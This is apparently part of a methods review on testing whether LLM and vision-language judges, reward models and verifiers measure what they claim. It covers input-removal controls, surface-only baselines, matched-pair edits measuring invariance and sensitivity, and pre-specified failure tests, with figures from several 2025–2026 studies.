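This key needs checking because the winner is always the paper's own method or a variant of it. Authors choose which examples to print and have an interest in judging their own output the best. Two raters who knew the field therefore answered 126 of the questions without seeing the key or the methods' names. They were told to judge by the stated criterion, not by which image looked most attractive, and they could answer "cannot tell".

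On the 88 questions that both raters decided, one chose the key 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%, against 32.7% by chance. They agreed with each other on 70.5% of these questions, with a kappa of 0.59. This is reasonable support for the key, but on 15 questions both raters chose the same output other than the key, so some of the judges' "errors" may be fair disagreements. On ten questions, none of the 21 judges chose the key, and typically 17 of them chose the same alternative. The raters saw six of those ten, and at least one rater agreed with the judges on four.

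The 126 questions were also cleaner than the full set. An audit had flagged 55 of the 309, mostly because one option was an input or reference picture rather than a method's output. The raters answered 24 such questions separately and matched the answer key on only 29% and 4% of them. Dropping all 55 raised Gemini's score to 72% and left the main conclusions unchanged.

The best judge did well by the usual standard. It matched the authors about as often as knowledgeable people did, and it scored higher, 80.9%, on the 47 questions where both raters chose the key. These results don't show that it applied the criterion in the question.

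### What the VisionQ controls rule out

Vu and colleagues then reran six of the judges, changing one part of the input at a time. The first four columns of the table give percentage agreement with the key, and the last gives the percentage of questions on which the judge chose the same output regardless of the order of the options.

| Judge | Standard question | "Which output is better overall?" | Blank tiles | Another question's images | Same choice in every order |
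|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 63.8 | 31.1 | 30.4 | 64.7 |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 61.2 | 52.4 | 30.4 | 26.9 | 51.1 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 58.6 | 55.3 | 27.8 | 27.5 | 44.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 56.0 | 51.8 | 26.9 | 30.7 | 51.5 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 53.7 | 52.1 | 30.1 | 31.4 | 41.1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 45.6 | 39.5 | 29.8 | 33.0 | 20.4 |
| Random choice | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 13.8 |

Without the right images, every judge fell to about chance. This rules out that the judges got their answers from the wording of the question, the position of the options, or something the wording brought to mind about the paper. It doesn't show that they used the right features of the images, because a white tile removes sharpness, colour and general polish along with the thin structures the question is about.

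The criterion made much less difference. When the question asked only which output was better overall, the judges lost between 1.6 and 8.7 points of accuracy and kept 86–97% of it. These percentages understate the criterion's importance because accuracy includes the correct answers that guessing would produce. Gemma-4-E4B would have kept 71% of its accuracy by guessing. The criterion clearly helped three of the six judges, including Gemini, but all six kept most of their advantage over chance without it, between 54% and 93%.

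This has two possible explanations, with different consequences. The judges may have largely ignored the criterion and picked whichever output made the best general impression. Or the criterion may have been redundant, because the authors' method often looks better in every respect in the examples they chose to print. If so, a judge that followed the criterion faithfully would still get most answers right when asked which output was better overall.

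The benchmark can't separate these explanations, because no question has an older method as the winner. Vu and colleagues acknowledge this and propose a set of questions in which two criteria favour different outputs from the same row. The human ratings don't settle the matter either, because the raters never answered the "better overall" version. Nobody knows how much their agreement with the key depended on the criterion.

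A smaller experiment gives some reason to doubt the judges. On 538 further questions, the researchers replaced the criterion with an unrelated one and gave the altered questions to three small Gemma models, one of which they had trained for this task. The models changed their answers on 16–30% of questions, compared with 10–15% when the researchers only reworded the original criterion, so the criterion's meaning had some effect. But none of the three agreed with the key more often when given the right criterion than when asked which output was better overall.

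A more direct test reverses the requirement. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) did this with 1,000 medical conversations. Another model rewrote the requirement to mean the opposite, while each chatbot response stayed the same. A response that met the original requirement should fail the reversed one, but the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict on only 16.8% of responses written by a Gemma model and 32.2% of those written by a Llama model.

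Some of those unchanged verdicts may have been correct, because a response that never mentions a drug fails both "recommends the drug" and "recommends against the drug". The judge is also small and old, and it also handled reversed responses poorly, changing its verdict on only 37.7% of pairs in which the response was reversed and the requirement stayed the same. The result is therefore weak evidence about current judges, but the test is worth copying if people check that each reversed requirement should change the verdict.

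### Order and recognition

Reordering the options in VisionQ changed many answers but moved average accuracy by only −1.6 to +3.7 points. The correct answers were spread evenly over the positions, so favouring one position could not raise a judge's score. But even Gemini changed its choice on more than a third of the questions, which matters to anyone who relies on a single verdict. On one four-option question, MiMo v2.5 chose one older method in two of the orders, another older method in a third, and the authors' method in the fourth.

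A judge might also have seen the published figures during training and recognised the authors' output. To test this, the researchers flipped every crop horizontally, which breaks an exact match with the published figure but leaves the outputs' relative quality unchanged. Accuracy changed by −0.3 points for Gemini, +1.0 for GPT-5.3-codex and +1.9 for Gemma-4-31B. This is evidence against simple recall of the figures, although a model might still recognise a mirrored picture or the typical look of a well-known method.

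The flipping changed which output Gemma-4-31B picked on 28.5% of the questions, but its accuracy barely moved because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. A team that removes information to test an evaluator should therefore count how many verdicts change as well as how many are right.

Test designers sometimes remove important information by accident. Many of the original figures included a reference picture, such as the input photograph or the correct result. The standard questions left it out, so they didn't fairly test whether a judge could assess fidelity to it. When the researchers restored the reference on the 205 questions where they could, five of the six judges improved, by 4.9 to 9.8 points, and only the smallest did worse. The raters' agreement with the key also rose, from 58.2% to 64.6% for one and from 43.0% to 55.7% for the other, though they were seeing the same items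 for a second time.

### Predictors that see only the surface

Another way to study shortcuts is to build a surface-only baseline, which predicts the human verdict or the answer key only from features such as length, punctuation and formatting. Its accuracy shows how well an evaluator could score on those labels without judging what they are meant to measure.

VisionQ includes a simple baseline of this kind. Programs that rate image quality picked the crop they rated highest, without access to the question. The best of them matched the key on 41.7% of questions, and one that measured only sharpness matched it on 36.2%. Gemini reached 63.8% without the criterion, so the general preference behind its choices must have involved more than sharpness.

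Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, applied the idea to five public sets of labels that researchers use to test judges and reward models. They trained three simple predictors on part of each set and tested them on the rest. One predictor received only the length of a response. Another received ten counts and rates covering punctuation, digits, capital letters and words such as "may" and "always". The last received strings of three to five characters. Four of the sets contain pairs of responses. For these, the predictors predicted which response the label favoured, so guessing would score 50%.

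| Label set | Origin of the labels | Pairs | Best surface-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | How the pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | How the pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How the pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |

RewardBench aimed to keep the preferred response no longer than the rejected one, so that evaluators couldn't succeed merely by choosing longer answers. This control reversed the length bias instead of removing it. The preferred response is longer in only 40.3% of pairs in the released set, so choosing the shorter response is right in 59.7%. RM-Bench came closest to chance because it includes each response in three styles and compares all the combinations, so style told a predictor little about which response was correct.

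The MT-Bench figure matters most for validation because its labels are human votes. A predictor that could not assess whether an answer was correct or helpful matched those votes 67.4% of the time, more than halfway from chance to the 81% at which Zheng and colleagues' raters agreed with one another. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it shows that an evaluator can use a shortcut to get much of the way from chance to human agreement.

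Why it works on MT-Bench is less clear. The voters may have liked long, well-formatted answers, or better answers may have been longer because they covered more of the question. Chen and colleagues say they can't tell from their data how much the votes reflected a preference for length. The surface features may also reveal which model wrote an answer, and the stronger models may usually have deserved to win.

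The predictors can also pick up some content. Five characters are enough for a word such as "sorry", which marks a refusal, and sometimes refusing is the right answer. Unlike an ordinary judge, the predictors were also trained on each set's own labels and could pick up its quirks. The researchers could train on one set and test on another for only two of the twenty combinations, and agreement corrected for chance was then only 0.16 and 0.11. If a judge has never seen the labels, its agreement with them is more likely to come from a general preference, such as for longer answers, than from the quirks of one dataset.

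The worst leaks occur when a label only records how an item was made. In a set of scientific claims built by some of the same researchers, the label recorded which side of the pair a response had been generated for, and the surface-only predictor was right on 99.6% of pairs. An evaluator's agreement with such labels is almost no evidence that it understands the claims.

A baseline should receive its items in the same form as the judge. If the judge compares pairs of responses, a baseline that sees one response at a time can learn that responses over 300 words tend to win, but not that the longer of two responses tends to win.

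These results describe label sets, so a high baseline score doesn't prove that any particular judge takes the same shortcut. To test a judge, a team can look separately at the pairs the baseline gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose the baseline matches people on 67% of pairs, and two judges each match them on 80%.

| Agreement with people | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs where the baseline is right (67%) | 80% | 95% |
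| Pairs where the baseline is wrong (33%) | 80% | 50% |
| All pairs | 80% | 80% |

Judge B does no better than chance on pairs where people preferred the less polished answer. These pairs may be harder for people too, so the team should check how often people agree with one another on them before attributing the result to a flaw in the judge.

A baseline that beats chance isn't always a sign of trouble either. Bagaria and colleagues trained classifiers on the text of medical grading criteria, without the responses being graded, and the classifiers predicted the judge's verdicts better than chance. The researchers treat this as a warning that the criteria carry hidden signals, but some requirements are harder to meet than others. Chatbots probably fail "gives the correct starting dose" more often than "suggests seeing a doctor", so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable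 from the criteria.

### Choosing and interpreting a removal

The right result depends on what the team takes away. A judge should be unaffected by some removals and badly affected by others.

| What the team removes or changes | Expected result for a valid judge | What a failure means |
|---|---|---|
| The criterion, replaced by "better overall" | Accuracy falls on items where the best output on the criterion is not the best overall | The judge follows a general preference |
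| The evidence, such as the image or source text | Accuracy falls to chance, or the judge answers "cannot tell" | The verdict rests on wording, prior knowledge or a leaked answer |
| The source, such as names or recognisable formatting | Verdicts stay the same | The judge favours particular systems or remembers their outputs |
| The order of the options | Verdicts stay the same | Position affects the verdict, so a single call is unreliable |

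The method's main weakness is that removing information can make an item unnatural. A judge in ordinary use never receives a row of blank tiles, and its behaviour when it does may not reflect how it normally works. In VisionQ, two of the six judges declined to answer 7–9% of the blank questions, while the other four always guessed. The missing images are obvious from a judge's input, whereas Wood's observers did not know that the prism was gone.

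Replacing the evidence with something ordinary, as Wood did with his piece of wood, avoids this problem but can create another. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches on mathematics problems. A small language model wrote eight solutions to each problem, and a reward model picked the one it scored highest. Without this selection, the language model averaged 24.8% correct on four test sets.

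| Question given to the reward model | Correct after selection |
|---|---|
| The right question | 35.2% |
| No question | 32.2% |
| A question from a different problem | 24.0% |

Deleting the question reduced the reward model's gain by less than a third, but substituting the wrong question eliminated it. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is internally consistent more than whether it answers the question. The deletion result fits that conclusion, but it could also arise because a worked solution usually repeats the problem's numbers and goal, so much of the question's information remains after the question is deleted. With the wrong question, even a perfect reward model would lose its gain, because all eight solutions would be wrong answers to the question it received. The wrong-question result does show that this reward model used the question when it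 was given one. If a verdict stays the same after information is removed, a team should check whether that information remains elsewhere in the item before drawing a conclusion.

A judge's verdicts can change with the evidence even if the judge doesn't understand it. *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026) gave vision-language judges sentences to label, with and without a picture that illustrated one sense of the sentence. If the picture had only added noise, about half of the changed labels would have moved toward the sense it showed. One judge exceeded that level, at 60%, while six fell below 40%, so the picture affected those six judges' labels without helping them recognize the sense it showed.

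Human readers can help to interpret a judge's results after information is removed, if they receive the same reduced items. Suppose readers who see only two summaries pick the more faithful one as often as readers who also have the source. The unfaithful summary may contradict itself or contain a claim that everyone knows is false. Getting those items right without the source is not a fault in the judge, and the team needs harder items to find out whether the judge uses the source at all.

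## Using matched pairs to separate the quality from everything else

Removing information from a judge's input often leaves an item that no real user would submit. Matched pairs avoid this because both versions of the item look natural. A valid judge should treat the versions differently when they differ in the intended quality and little else, and give both the same verdict when they differ only in wording or layout.

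The method needs two kinds of edit. A quality-changing edit alters the property under test and as little else as possible, so the original and edited versions form a content-matched control. A quality-preserving edit changes surface features but not the correct verdict. A sham edit is a quality-preserving edit made by the same procedure as a quality-changing one, like a placebo in a drug trial.

Chen and colleagues point out that whether an edit changes the quality being judged depends on the criterion. Making a sentence more formal, for example, changes its tone but not its accuracy. The size of an edit is a poor guide, because replacing "some" with "all" can make a claim false, while rewriting a whole paragraph can leave its meaning intact.

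### Invariance and sensitivity

Invariance, or S, is how often a verdict stays the same after a quality-preserving edit. Sensitivity, or R, is how often it changes after a quality-changing edit. If x is an item, Tx is the edited item and J is the judge, then

S = P(J(Tx) = J(x)) over quality-preserving edits

R = P(J(Tx) ≠ J(x)) over quality-changing edits

Chen and colleagues prove that neither S nor R limits the other, since they come from separate sets of edits. A judge that fails every item has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Both average 0.5, so they can't be distinguished by their averages. A judge that decides by coin toss also scores about 0.5 on each measure. R therefore means little unless it is well above 1 − S, the rate at which verdicts change for no good reason.

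Most tests of LLM judges measure only invariance, meaning whether the verdict stays the same when length, formatting or the order of the options changes, so a judge that fails every response would pass them all.

### Seven judges and overstated claims

Chen and colleagues measured both properties for one quality, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. One language model wrote the edits, and a model from another family checked that the facts had stayed the same. Three people then judged whether each edit had changed the quality. They saw the two sentences in random order alongside the evidence, without knowing which was the original. They could answer that one sentence claimed too much, that neither did, or that they couldn't tell.

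The annotators labelled 478 pairs, and any two annotators agreed on about 85% of them. The researchers kept an edit only if most annotators confirmed that it had worked as intended, which left 246 quality-changing edits and 96 quality-preserving ones.

An earlier version of the procedure shows why people had to make this decision. It also kept an edit only if the checking model classified it as making the claim broader, and the model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more certain. The model's notes described each change but marked it as unimportant. A test built from the surviving edits would have contained only changes that a model could already detect, so every judge would have looked more sensitive than it was.

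Across seven judges, S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. This means the judges kept their verdicts after 94.5% of the edits that should not have mattered, but also after 68% of the edits that should have mattered. R ranged from 0.561 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.093 for Llama 4 Scout. The judges had some sensitivity to the quality, since they changed their verdicts about six times as often after quality-changing edits as after the others.

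All seven judges are small or inexpensive models, so the strongest current models may do better. The paper covers four domains, but its edits all test the same quality, so the result may not hold for others, such as fluency or humour. A judge can also lower its score without changing its verdict if the score stays on the same side of the pass mark.

For this reason, judges must be compared at equal S. Suppose judge A changes its verdict after 55% of quality-changing edits and 20% of quality-preserving edits, while judge B does so after 45% and 5%. Moving judge A's pass mark until its S matches judge B's 0.95 might reduce its R to 0.25, and judge B would then be clearly better. Chen and colleagues asked each judge for a score and chose a pass mark that gave an S of at least 0.90.

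This also helps to separate sensitivity from noise. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same score again on only 41% of items, but noise can't explain most of its high R of 0.561, because its verdicts changed after only 8.3% of quality-preserving edits.

### Widening a claim and strengthening it

A claim can go beyond its evidence by covering more cases or by sounding more certain. In the sentence "The drug may reduce pain in adults with arthritis," deleting "with arthritis" widens the claim, and changing "may reduce" to "reduces" strengthens it. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 38.3% of widening edits and 26.2% of strengthening edits.

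| Edit | Type | Verdict changed |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | Widening | 44.5% |
| Extension to a neighbouring field | Widening | 44.5% |
| Single observation restated as a general fact | Widening | 35.8% |
| Wider population | Widening | 29.9% |
| Conditions removed | Strengthening | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added, such as "substantially" | Strengthening | 23.5% |
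| Hedge removed, such as "may" | Strengthening | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | Quality-preserving | 8.4% |
| More formal style | Quality-preserving | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | Quality-preserving | 2.9% |

The gap between widening and strengthening was in the same direction for all seven judges, though for one it was only 0.003. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the judges slightly favoured longer sentences and widening edits tended to lengthen the sentence, which should have made those edits harder to catch.

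The two categories are less distinct than the averages suggest, because the judges detected removed conditions more often than two of the widening edits. After seeing the results, Chen and colleagues tried another grouping, which fitted somewhat better. It separates edits to an explicit part of the claim's scope from edits to words expressing certainty or degree. Under either grouping, a missing "may" is among the changes judges are most likely to overlook, so a team using a judge to catch overstatement should test that edit separately.

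### Proving that an edit preserved the quality

A score may fall after a supposedly harmless change because the change did real harm. *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* (Huang, Song and Chen, 2026) introduces EditJudgeBias, a benchmark that checks for this. It contains 1,196 AI-edited images, each with its source image and an editing instruction such as "remove the car". Five vision-language judges scored each result from 1 to 10 on following the instruction, editing quality and preserving the rest of the image.

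The researchers then added 13 cues, which are changes that should not affect how well the AI system carried out the request. Ten alter the image, for example by brightening it, adding a border or placing a small sticker away from the edited area. Two add text to the judge's prompt, either naming the model that made the image or falsely claiming that other reviewers liked it. The last swaps the order of two images in a comparison.

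| Check | What the researchers did | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Sham edit | Saved the image again as a high-quality JPEG | Score changes when nothing visible has changed |
| Repeated query | Judged 200 unaltered items again | Score changes on identical input |
| Positive control | Undid or blurred the requested edit | Whether the checkers can detect real damage |
| Human check | Asked people whether the cue had changed the result | Whether the cue preserved the quality |

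The sham edit and the repeated queries give a noise floor, the amount by which scores move when nothing relevant has changed. Naming the model changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's instruction scores by an average of 1.78 points per image, but the sham edit moved them by about 1.75 points, so the size of the change is not evidence of a serious bias. The changes after naming the model also went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, leaving an average shift of only +0.12.

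Three vision-language models compared the images with and without each cue and reported whether the requested edit had suffered. The positive control showed that one of them, GPT-4o mini, was a weak checker. It detected most of the blurred edits, but when the researchers undid the requested edit completely, it flagged only 3 of 93 images. Its approval of at least 90% of the images for every cue is therefore almost no evidence that those images still follow the instruction. Gemini 3.5 Flash caught most of the complete reversals and about half of the mildest ones.

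Annotators checked 30 examples of each image cue. One batch of 180 items included 30 sham edits, and the annotators did not know which cue an item was meant to test. The answer key was in a file whose name included an instruction not to open it before finishing, so the blinding depended on their honesty. Four of the five cues in this batch had no failures, and neither did the sham edits. A second annotator agreed with the first on 98.3% of 60 shared items.

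Zero failures in 30 is good evidence that the cues rarely spoiled the requested edit, but the true failure rate could still be about 10%. The annotators also knew the hypothesis, and although the cues' names were hidden, they could still see the cues themselves, such as a sticker.

### How the cues moved the judges

The table gives the range of average shifts across the five judges, in points on the 10-point scale.

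| Cue | Following the instruction | Preserving detail |
|---|---|---|
| False report of high ratings | +0.24 to +0.45 | +0.21 to +0.69 |
| Higher saturation | −0.09 to +0.10 | −0.08 to +0.03 |
| Higher brightness | −0.11 to +0.08 | −0.32 to −0.09 |
| Black border | −0.26 to +0.05 | −1.06 to −0.40 |
| Text over the image | −0.67 to −0.17 | −0.92 to −0.21 |
| Sticker | −1.04 to −0.63 | −1.71 to −0.45 |

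The first column is stronger evidence of bias than the second. People checked only whether the AI system had still carried out the request. A sticker doesn't bring back a car that the system removed, so the instruction score should not fall. But the sticker covers part of the photograph, so a judge could reasonably deduct points for lost detail. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they would need human ratings of both versions on all three scales to separate bias from fair deductions.

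The false report needs no such check because it leaves the image unchanged. It also had large effects when judges compared two images. Agreement with people fell by 19 to 29 percentage points for all five judges when the prompt claimed that 90% of human evaluators preferred the image people had actually rejected.

Swapping the order of the images reversed 60.9% of Qwen 3.5's verdicts, while asking the same question again reversed only 10.5%. For a sixth judge, which the researchers analysed separately, the figures were 45.5% and 1.2%. Repeating the question alone would not have revealed this effect of position. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* found smaller effects on pairs of text responses, where swapping the order reversed 32% of verdicts from a very small Qwen model and 12–15% from stronger MiniMax models.

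A common remedy for verdicts that depend on order is to ask in both orders and keep only the verdicts that agree, though these can still be wrong. With Kimi K2.5, this raised agreement with people from 87.8% to 92.8% of decided pairs and left 79% of pairs with a winner. With Qwen 3.5, agreement with people fell from 49.9% to 36.7% of decided pairs, and only 31% of pairs still had a winner.

### Whether combining judges raises sensitivity

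Chen and colleagues predict that combining several judges, or several runs of one judge, would raise S without affecting R, but they had not tested this. Their proof shows that a judge can have any combination of S and R, but it doesn't show that a panel has the same R as its members.

A majority vote could even lower R. Suppose three judges all pass the original item, and each changes its verdict after 31.9% of quality-changing edits and 5.5% of quality-preserving ones. If they do so independently, at least two of the three change their verdicts after 24% of quality-changing edits and 0.9% of quality-preserving ones. S would rise from 0.945 for a single judge to 0.991 for the panel, but R would fall from 0.319 to 0.240. The team could move the pass mark to trade some of the extra invariance for sensitivity. The amount of sensitivity regained would depend on whether the judges had missed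 different edits.

Combining judges doesn't always produce invariance either. Huang and colleagues put their five judges' scores on a common scale and took the median for each image. The sticker still lowered the median by 0.45 standard deviations, and the false report of high ratings raised it by 0.16. Naming the model no longer had an effect, because it had raised some judges' scores and lowered others'.

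Evidence from other tasks is mixed. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026), a majority vote of three models caught more policy-violating content than single models did and wrongly flagged less of the rest. Experts had settled the correct labels, so both gains are real. In *STRIVE* (2026), which tests judgments of plausibility, all 11 judge configurations got the same 5 of the 30 hardest-to-settle items wrong by the human standard, so no vote among them could have corrected those. Correlated errors would produce this pattern. Neither study used matched pairs to measure R before and after combining judges, so the prediction remains untested.

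### Edits that change more than intended

Matched pairs most often fail because the edit changes something besides its target. In EditJudgeBias, one cue placed a magnified copy of the edited area in a corner of the image. It lowered the judges' average scores for editing quality by 0.15 to 2.15 points. But the annotators said this cue had changed the result at least slightly in 11 of 30 cases, compared with none of the 30 sham edits. The enlargement may have made real flaws easier to see, in which case a lower score was fair. Huang and colleagues reported this cue separately and left it out of their totals.

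Chen and colleagues had a worse problem with edits meant only to lengthen a sentence. The model that wrote them added phrases such as "as is well known" and "as is often observed", which look like filler but assert something the evidence doesn't support. In 67.4% of 46 pairs from the first batch, most annotators said that one version claimed more than the other. Without the human check, the researchers would have penalised judges for detecting a real change.

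Rewriting the model's instructions three times didn't stop it. A simple program that rejected sentences containing phrases from a fixed list did much better, cutting the rate to 10.9%. The annotators still disagreed. One thought that adding a description, such as "aerosols, the artificially designed particles", made a sentence claim more, while the other two almost never did. The instructions had not covered this case. The researchers excluded both kinds of lengthening edit, as their rules required.

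As a result, the S of 0.945 covers only formatting, formality and clause order. It would probably be lower if it also covered length, one of the best-known influences on LLM judges.

An edit can also fail by changing too little. When the model was supposed to restate a single observation as a general fact, the annotators confirmed that the claim had become broader in only 58% of cases. If the other 42% had stayed in the test, a judge that correctly found no difference would have looked insensitive.

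Language models can help screen edits. *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026) gave two models 529 pairs of reviews in which someone had tried to change the opinion of the food or the service. People had found that 89 of these edits didn't work, and each model rejected 84% of those. Of the pairs the models accepted, 94% were correct by the human labels. This could save annotators a lot of time, but people still need to check a sample of both the accepted and the rejected edits. A screening model may make the same mistakes as the judge, as the one that rejected all 12 strengthening edits probably did.

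### Subtle defects and style-matched shams

Sensitivity also depends on how obvious the quality-changing edits are. *What Proves You Wrong* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied a judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, that chooses the better of two research proposals or declares a tie. Each proposal describes a small experiment and states in advance what result would refute the hypothesis.

The researchers took 20 proposals and damaged one part of each at a time, first with an obvious defect and then with a subtle one. For the subtle defects they also wrote sham edits, which reworded the same part in a similar style without weakening it. The judge compared every edited version with the clean original in both orders, giving 40 comparisons for each part and type of edit. The adjusted preference subtracts any tendency to prefer the original merely because the other version has been reworded:

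adjusted preference = P(clean version wins against subtle defect) − P(clean version wins against sham)

| Damaged part | Clean wins against obvious defect | Adjusted preference, subtle defect |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding in earlier papers | 40 of 40 | 0.550 |
| Choice of measurement | 40 of 40 | 0.775 |
| Result that would refute the hypothesis | 40 of 40 | 0.537 |

All 120 comparisons with sham edits were ties, so the second term was zero and rewording alone did not hurt a proposal. The judge therefore chose the clean version in about 62% of comparisons with subtle defects, compared with 100% for obvious ones. A team that tested only obvious defects would have greatly overestimated the judge's sensitivity.

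The exact rates may be unreliable because two validators agreed on which part an edit had damaged in only 66% of cases, and 8 of the 20 proposals needed replacement wording after the first attempts looked unnatural. The ties show that this judge did not react to the sham edits, but not that people would consider the tied versions equal in quality. Ties would also occur if the sham edits were gentler than the real ones.

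Matched pairs can also test a quality that rarely varies in ordinary outputs. The judge gave the two ordinary proposals in a pair different scores for stating a refuting result in only 33 of 180 judgments. Most of these proposals probably met the requirement. The judge seems able to assess it, since it chose the clean version every time the researchers obviously damaged that part of a proposal.

### Choosing realistic wrong answers

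For a verifier, the quality-changing edit usually turns a correct answer into a wrong one. Using 400 videos, Weng and Huang (2026) found in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* that the type of wrong answer can determine which verifier looks best. For one video, the correct answer to a question about the state of some jars is that they are partly hidden when a mobile phone first appears.

The researchers paired each correct statement with two wrong ones. One example concerns whether some jars are fully visible when a phone appears. The event-denial negative says that the phone never appears. The content-matched negative keeps the event but changes one detail, saying that the jars are fully visible when the phone appears. A verifier can reject the first by finding the phone, but to reject the second it must also check the jars. Two annotators who didn't know which statement was which watched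 the full videos, and both confirmed the intended labels for 383 of the 400 videos with each type of negative.

The researchers tested four open models, each answering either directly or after writing out its reasoning, for a total of eight verifiers. They repeatedly chose the most accurate verifier on 320 videos and tested it on the other 80. When they measured accuracy on event denials, they always chose InternVL3.5-38B answering directly. When they measured it on content-matched negatives, they always chose Qwen3-VL-32B, usually answering directly and otherwise with reasoning.

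| Selected on | Accuracy on event denials | Accuracy on content-matched negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Event denials | 81.9% | 54.1% |
| Content-matched negatives | 55.8% | 63.0% |

Selecting on event denials therefore lowered accuracy on content-matched negatives by 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3). InternVL's strength on event denials also depended only partly on the videos. It scored 86.5% with them and still scored 74.6% without them, perhaps because a statement that a named event never happens sounds wrong in a test about that event.

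The better type of negative depends on which errors will occur when the verifier is used. Weng and Huang asked another model the same questions and classified 100 of its wrong answers by hand. The model got a detail wrong in 73 and denied the event in only 3. The remaining 24 had other kinds of errors, which neither type of negative tests.

They also used the verifiers for reranking. The other model wrote five answers to each question, and each verifier kept the one it scored highest. The ranges below allow for a few answers whose correctness was unclear.

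| Method of choosing | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| First answer, no verifier | 44.0% |
| InternVL3.5-38B, best on event denials | 47.8–48.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, best on content-matched negatives | 53.3–53.5% |
| Perfect choice among the five | 72.3–72.5% |

The verifier selected on event denials gave about half the improvement of the other one. The size of this difference is less certain than its direction. When the videos were split into halves a different way, the difference was 4.75 points, which was not statistically significant. The models are also mid-sized.

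Even with well-matched wrong answers, a low score may reflect how the verifier has to answer. In another experiment, Weng and Huang used simple diagrams of a shell game, in which a ball moves between three cups, and a similar game with switches. Two written accounts had the same start and end but differed in the middle. The first account was true of one video, and the second was true of another. A verifier succeeded only if it chose the correct account for both videos, so it couldn't succeed by always choosing the same one.

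When they answered directly, the four models succeeded on 2–9% of these pairs. Guessing would have given 25%, but the models usually chose the same account for both videos. When they wrote out their reasoning first, three of the four succeeded on 70–100%. On the natural videos, where the models first had to find the event, reasoning brought no significant gain for any model and lowered accuracy on event denials by about 23 points for two of them. A team should therefore test a verifier with the same prompt and reasoning settings it will use in practice.

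### A matched pair of prose passages

Suppose a magazine's definition of good prose includes letting readers infer a character's feelings from her actions. To test whether a judge recognises this, an editor writes a short passage and two edited versions of it.

| Version | Passage | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Mara set two plates on the table, then put one back in the cupboard. She ate standing at the sink, with the radio on. | – |
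| Sham edit | Mara set two plates on the table, then put one back in the cupboard. She ate at the sink, standing, with the radio on. | No |
| Quality-changing edit | Mara set two plates on the table, then put one back in the cupboard. She ate at the sink, lonely, with the radio on. | Yes |

All three passages have 24 words. The two edited versions differ by a single word in the same position, so the edits disrupt the rhythm almost equally. The editor first wrote "missing her husband" instead of "lonely". That also named a feeling, but it added a husband to the story, and a judge might have preferred either version because of him.

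Twenty readers then compare the original with each edited version, in random order and without knowing which is the original. They say whether both passages describe the same events and which one relies more on actions to convey the feeling. They can also answer "no difference" or "cannot tell". The team has decided to keep an edit only if at least 75% of readers give the intended answer. Seventeen of the 20 choose the original over the quality-changing edit, and 16 see no difference between the original and the sham edit, so both edits stay in the test.

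The judge then scores each passage separately from 1 to 10 on the same criterion, with a pass mark of 7. It gives the original 8, the sham edit 8 and the quality-changing edit 7. All three pass, so the judge is right about the sham edit but misses the real change. The one-point drop could be ordinary variation, because the original's scores also range from 7 to 8 when the team submits it five more times.

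One passage is weak evidence about a judge, so the team repeats the process with 100 passages. If the verdict stays the same after 94 of the 100 sham edits and changes after 40 of the 100 quality-changing edits, S is 0.94 and R is 0.40.

The edits also need to vary, because a judge could catch this one by looking for the word "lonely". In some pairs the edit should explain the feeling without naming it, for example by adding that there was nobody else to feed. In others the edit should improve the original. Otherwise a judge that preferred unedited text would appear to recognise good prose.

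## Fixing the failure tests before the key is opened

In the prose example, the magazine's judge had a sensitivity of 0.40, but the example doesn't establish whether that is good enough. A team that wants to use the judge could see this figure and then decide that it only needed 0.35. A pre-specified failure test prevents this because the team writes down, before seeing the data, what result it will count as a failure.

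Unless the failure test is fixed before the key is opened, an evaluator can hardly fail, because there are so many ways to analyse a validation. For example, four versions of the judge's prompt, three sets of items, two ways of handling ties and three statistics give 72 results, and at least one will probably look good even if the judge is poor.

*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) shows how much the freedom to choose models and prompts can matter. It used many combinations of them to grade students' answers on 103 criteria, and applied the alternative annotator test, which checks whether a judge can stand in for human raters. Of the 5,787 combinations evaluated, 42% passed, but 87% of the criteria had at least one combination that passed.

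Each criterion had about 56 combinations. If 56 judges all deserved to fail, and each had an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, at least one would pass 94% of the time. The real combinations share models and prompts, so the figure would be lower. Many of the passes were probably deserved, but only testing on new answers can show which ones were lucky.

The choice of statistic can also decide the outcome. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. The overall figure is higher because some prompts get better responses than others, and the judge's scores reflect that. A system that picks the best of four responses has to distinguish between responses to the same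 prompt. Picking by this judge's scores gave only 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have given.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends against using a judge whose squared correlation with human raters is below 0.2. By that rule, Landesberg's judge would narrowly pass on the overall correlation (0.22 when squared) and clearly fail on the other (0.07).

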